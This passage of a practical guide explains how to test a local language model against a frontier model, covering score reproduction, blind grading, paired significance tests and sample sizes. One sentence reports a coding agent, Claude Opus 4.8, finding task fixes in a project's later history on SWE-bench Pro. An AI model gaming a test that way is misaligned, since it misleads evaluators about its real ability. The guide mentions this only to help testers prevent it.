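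Which model a user chooses after trying both can help separate quality from price. Someone who tries a cheap model but keeps paying for an expensive one must think the expensive one is better for their work, whereas moving to the cheap model shows only that it is good enough. The strongest evidence for a local model comes from people who could afford either, have no privacy constraint, and still prefer the local one. User reports are therefore most useful when the writer says what they used before, what they switched to and whether they switched back.

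### When users' agreement should outweigh a leaderboard

User reports deserve more trust than a leaderboard when many people independently describe the same specific failure in work the leaderboard doesn't cover. Reports from twenty people who downloaded the same faulty conversion of a model count as one observation, while reports from five people using different engines and different copies count as nearly five. If those five all report, for example, that the model stops calling tools after about an hour, the fault is probably real, and a high score on short tasks is no reason to doubt it.

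Agreement among users is also stronger evidence a month or two after a model's release. By then the promotional posts have stopped, engine developers have fixed the early bugs, and the people still posting have used the model for real work. If experienced users have gone back to an older model despite the new one's higher score, a prospective buyer has a good reason to wait.

Benchmark leaderboards are a better guide than user reports when differences are small or mistakes are hard to see. Users can't sense a 3-point gap in success rate, which takes thousands of tasks to measure, and METR's trial suggests that they can miss even large effects on speed. A thousand satisfied users are weak evidence that a model gives correct drug doses, because most of them would be just as satisfied with a wrong dose in a well-written answer. For such work, a test with a checked answer key should outweigh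 any amount of praise. It should also outweigh a preference leaderboard, because the voters can't see the mistakes either.

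## How to compare a local model with a frontier model yourself

Anyone who can run a local model can also test it against a frontier model on their own work. The steps below follow the order that professional evaluators use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out much of that order. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. The guide is for organisations that test models for other people, and it leaves out agents, so a home user has to adapt some of the advice.

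### State the question

Someone who wants to know whether Qwen3.8-27B on their own graphics card could replace a frontier model they pay for should run both models in the harness they already use. If they would change tools along with the model, they should instead run each model in the harness that works best for it. In either case, the International Network advises using the same criteria and grader for both models.

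The user should also write down beforehand which result would change their mind. Someone who would keep a frontier subscription for a 20-point lead and cancel it for a 5-point lead needs far fewer tasks than someone who wants an exact figure. The note should include the number of tasks and the grading rules, because it is easy to stop testing when the preferred model happens to be ahead.

### Reproduce a published score

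CAISI checked its copy of GLM-5.2 by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, partly to confirm that storing the model at 8 bits had reduced its accuracy only a little. A home user can run the same check with any public test that has an answer key and a score from the developer. A local model that generates 20 tokens a second and uses 5,000 tokens per answer would need about 14 hours for GPQA Diamond's 198 questions.

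Contamination doesn't invalidate this check, because anything the model memorised in training is in its weights and raises both the developer's score and the home score. If the developer reported 90% and the home copy scores 78% on 200 questions, the home copy has missed about 24 more than the reported score implies, with nominally the same weights. The likely causes are heavy quantization, the engine, the chat template, the prompt or a limit on answer length, which is the easiest to check.

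The developer may also have published its best run or used settings it didn't describe. To check, the user can pay a hosting company to run the same questions on the uncompressed model. If the host's score matches the developer's, the problem is in the user's local setup. A shortfall of 3 or 4 points isn't worth investigating, because Pape and colleagues found differences of about that size or more between engines on GPQA Diamond for every model they tested.

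A matching score shows that the local copy works about as well as the developer's on that kind of question, but not that the model is good, because both scores may be inflated. Multiple-choice questions also don't test tool calls or long conversations, so it is worth sending the model about twenty tool requests and reading the raw output.

### Collect unpublished tasks

The best source of tasks is finished work that never appeared online, such as the last hundred bugs a developer fixed or the last hundred letters an office sent. The user already knows what a good result looks like. Taking every task from a period is better than choosing memorable ones, because people tend to remember the tasks that a model failed. Hard tasks reveal differences between the models faster, but a test of only hard tasks will show a larger gap than the user would notice in an ordinary week.

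If the test tasks come from finished work, a coding agent can find the fix in the project's later history, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on some SWE-bench Pro tasks. Each task should therefore start from a copy of the project without that history.

Tasks from the same project aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the project will fail several of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the effect of this kind of grouping on DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage. The standard error was 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for the grouping and 0.44 when it didn't. A hundred tasks from twenty projects therefore give more information about a model than a hundred from two.

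Some tasks should go toward adjusting prompts and settings, and those can't count in the final score. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test. With 100 tasks, that would leave about 30 for the final test, enough to detect only gaps of about 23 points or more. The Network also says that the number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage, so a home user can reasonably tune on 15 tasks and test on the rest. Both models should get the same amount of tuning, since tuning only the local model would bias the result.

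### Run both models and record the settings

Each model should attempt each task several times, starting each time with a fresh copy of the task and a new conversation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that random variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, and averaging repeated runs reduces that variation. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest gap a 198-question test could detect fell from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten.

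Lowering the temperature to make the answers less random is a poor way to reduce noise in the scores. Miller shows that it can shift a model's average score and even make the results noisier, by turning a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right.

The table combines the recording advice of Verma, Pape and colleagues and *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering tests.

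| What to record | Local model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | file name, revision and precision | exact identifier, and the snapshot if there is one |
| Software | engine, version and every option changed from its default | provider, or the router and the company it chose for each request |
| Hardware | graphics card and driver | usually unknown |
| Generation | temperature, other sampling settings, seed, reasoning effort, context and output limits | the same, where the service allows it |
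| Harness | version, prompts, tools, web access, retries | the same |
| Time | date and minutes per task | date, hour and minutes per task |

The test date matters most for the hosted model, because its provider can change the model or the software behind it without changing the name. The full transcripts are also worth keeping, because they show whether a model failed at the task or misread an instruction, and they let the user apply a corrected grading rule later without rerunning the tests.

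### Grade without knowing which model answered

A program should check the results wherever it can. For everything else, a short script can replace the model's name on each answer with a random number and keep the key in a separate file. The user then grades all the answers against the written rules before opening the key.

Blinding can fail, since a regular user may recognise a model's style. A simple check is to guess the model while grading. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, somebody else should grade a sample. Grading 20 answers again a week later shows how consistent the grader is. Careless grading doesn't favour either model, but it hides differences. If the grader gets a share e of the verdicts wrong at random, the measured gap is

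measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

so a 10% error rate turns a 10-point gap into 8 points.

A language model can do the grading when there are too many answers for a person to grade. The International Network recommends first comparing the model's grades with human grades on a representative sample. Using a judge from a third company is also sensible, in case a model gives higher grades to answers that resemble its own.

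### Record cost, time and repair

Besides whether the model succeeded, the user should record the price of the model's work on each task, how long the answer took to arrive, and how many minutes they spent reviewing and repairing it. A timer is necessary because the developers in METR's trial misjudged whether AI had made them faster or slower.

Timing the human work on each task can also reveal a difference between the models that pass-or-fail results leave unclear. Suppose the local model's answers need 3 more minutes of human work per task on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 10 minutes across tasks. Over 100 tasks, the standard error is 1 minute, so the 3-minute difference is clear.

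### A worked example

In a test of 100 tasks, the frontier model solves 70 and the local model solves 60.

| | Local model solved it | Local model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model solved it | 52 | 18 |
| Frontier model failed | 8 | 22 |

If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.067

and the 10-point lead would be about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence. But both models took the same tasks, so only the 26 that one model solved and the other failed count, and the frontier model won 18 of them.

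If the models were equally good, each of those 26 tasks would be a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,8)] / 2²⁶ = 0.076

where C(26,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 26. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this one falls just short.

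The common approximation divides the difference, 10, by √26 and gives a p of almost exactly 0.05, so whether the result counts as significant could depend on the formula. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a similar case on a public leaderboard, where two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions had a p of 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. A range is more useful here than a verdict on significance. The frontier model's lead is probably between 0 and 20 points, and 10 is the best estimate.

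#### How many tasks would settle it

Let d be the share of tasks that only one of the models solves and δ the true gap. The number of tasks needed is, in a form equivalent to Kotawala's formula,

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. In the example, d is 0.26. The last column assumes that grading takes five minutes per answer.

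| True gap | Tasks needed | Time to grade both models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 43 | 7 hours |
| 10 points | 196 | 33 hours |
| 5 points | 808 | 135 hours |
| 3 points | about 2,260 | 377 hours |

With 100 tasks, the user had only about an even chance of detecting a true 10-point gap. Doubling the number of tasks would probably have been enough to detect it. Testing for a 3-point gap is impractical for an individual, because grading would take more than nine working weeks and the local model alone would run for a month at 20 minutes a task. Two similar models would disagree on fewer tasks, which makes the test shorter, but even at 15% disagreement it would need about 1,300 tasks. The gaps between local and frontier models tend to be larger than 3 points. Detecting Liu and Han's 16-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B would take about 70 tasks.

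Pairing, or testing both models on the same tasks, reduces the number of tasks you need. If you test each model on different tasks, you need about 350 per model to detect a 10-point difference. Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 leaderboard comparisons. Several popular sample-size calculators are easy to misuse for paired tests. To compare models that score 65% and 60%, with a modest correlation between their answers, you need 1,028 questions, but applying the textbook correction for pairing to the results from three of the five calculators he tried gives 515.

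Repeated runs reduce the number of tasks needed but not the amount of grading. Suppose half of the example's variance of 0.25 (d − δ²) is luck between attempts. Three runs per task would shrink that half to a third of its size, and the test would need about 131 tasks instead of 196. The user would then have 393 answers per model to grade instead of 196, so repeated runs are worthwhile mainly when a program does the grading. Each task's score is the share of its runs that succeeded. Counting 131 tasks with three runs as 393 separate tasks would make the result look more certain than it is.

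#### Testing several local models at once

Testing five models and keeping the best makes lucky results more likely. With five independent comparisons between equally good models, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 23%. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how consistently they interpreted a small set of prompts, then repeated the ranking on random resamples of the prompts. The two worst models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the resamples, but the top two did so in only 68%. That measure was unusually unstable, so the percentages won't apply to other tests, but the worst models will probably still be easier to identify than the best. A small test is therefore useful for discarding the worst candidates, and a longer test on new tasks can then compare the remaining two.

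### Tools and checklists

Inspect, an evaluation program from the UK's AI Security Institute, suits this procedure because it can run both models. Inspect's *Model Providers* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside local engines such as vLLM, Ollama, SGLang and llama-cpp-python. A user can write a task once, run it on a subscription model and a local model, and get logs in the same format. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent for its tests of GLM-5.2.

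The other widely used program, lm-evaluation-harness, is more convenient for the reproduction check because it comes with many public benchmarks. It can repeat questions, and it saves the result for each question, which a paired comparison needs. Its Python function leaves the chat template off by default, so someone who tests a chat model without noticing could get a low score and blame the quantization. The package's page, lm-eval, also explains how to test the compressed files that llama.cpp uses, but the program loads them through Hugging Face's software. This tests the file but wouldn't reveal a fault in llama.cpp or Ollama.

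*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library for testing whether the gap between two models could be due to chance. It reads lm-evaluation-harness results or a plain table with a row for each task and model. Its main test randomly swaps the two models' scores on each task many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. The test also works for partial scores and minutes of repair. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After a correction for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. The reanalysis used only total scores, so a paired analysis might have found some of those gaps significant.

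Kadvani and colleagues end their survey of quantized models with a checklist for published measurements:

1. the exact model file and revision, the same for speed and accuracy
2. the engine, its version and every option changed from its default
3. the model and number of graphics cards
4. the length of prompts and answers, the number of simultaneous requests, and whether the speed includes reading the prompt
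5. the speed of the 16-bit version on the same software
6. the test harness and version, worked examples, chat template, reasoning mode, number of questions and standard errors
7. the texts that guided the rounding, with confirmation that none of them is in the test

None of the surveyed sources met all seven criteria on the list, and none reported standard errors. Most home users will have to skip the fifth, since a 16-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B doesn't fit on a consumer graphics card. The first, second and sixth matter most for comparing answers. The list doesn't cover hosted models, for which the date and exact identifier are essential.

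### Objections to a small private test

A few dozen tasks can't rank similar models, but they can rule out some possibilities. In the worked example, the result makes it very unlikely that the local model is 10 points better or 30 points worse. But a p of 0.08 doesn't show that the models are equal. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways of correcting bias in AI graders, advises reading a non-significant result on its 400 test items as a lack of evidence for an effect at that sample size. That caution applies even more to 100 items.

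A single grader also has personal tastes, and another person might prefer the other model's work, which is a good reason not to publish the result as a general ranking. This matters much less when graders are choosing a model for their own work, because they will also be judging its answers afterwards. If the answers go to a client or a colleague, that person should grade some of them.

Results also go out of date, because the frontier model may change without notice and an engine update can fix or break a tool parser. The tasks, rules and scripts stay usable for longer, so after an update the user can rerun only the model that changed and compare its new answers with the saved ones. It is worth rerunning ten or twenty tasks before reusing a hosted model's old answers, to check whether it still behaves the same way. Restarting the software can also change a few answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland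 started the same 4-bit model three times in vLLM, and pairs of runs differed on 4 or 22 of 2,400 answers, so a few different answers aren't a sign that the model has changed.

Sending tasks to a hosted model exposes them to its provider, along with the answers if the user pastes in corrections. Before the test, the user should check whether the provider keeps the data or trains on it, and should remove names and account numbers. Even with good terms, it is safer to assume that the provider's future models could be trained on the tasks. An old set could then inflate the score of next year's frontier model but not that of a local model whose developer never saw the tasks. Adding new tasks each month and keeping some in reserve that have never left the computer reduces this bias.

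Some documents, such as a doctor's or lawyer's files, can't be sent to an outside service. To test the frontier model, the user can write matching tasks with invented people and facts, as Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8k. If the real work could never go to a hosted model, the user's time is better spent comparing the local models that fit on the office computer.
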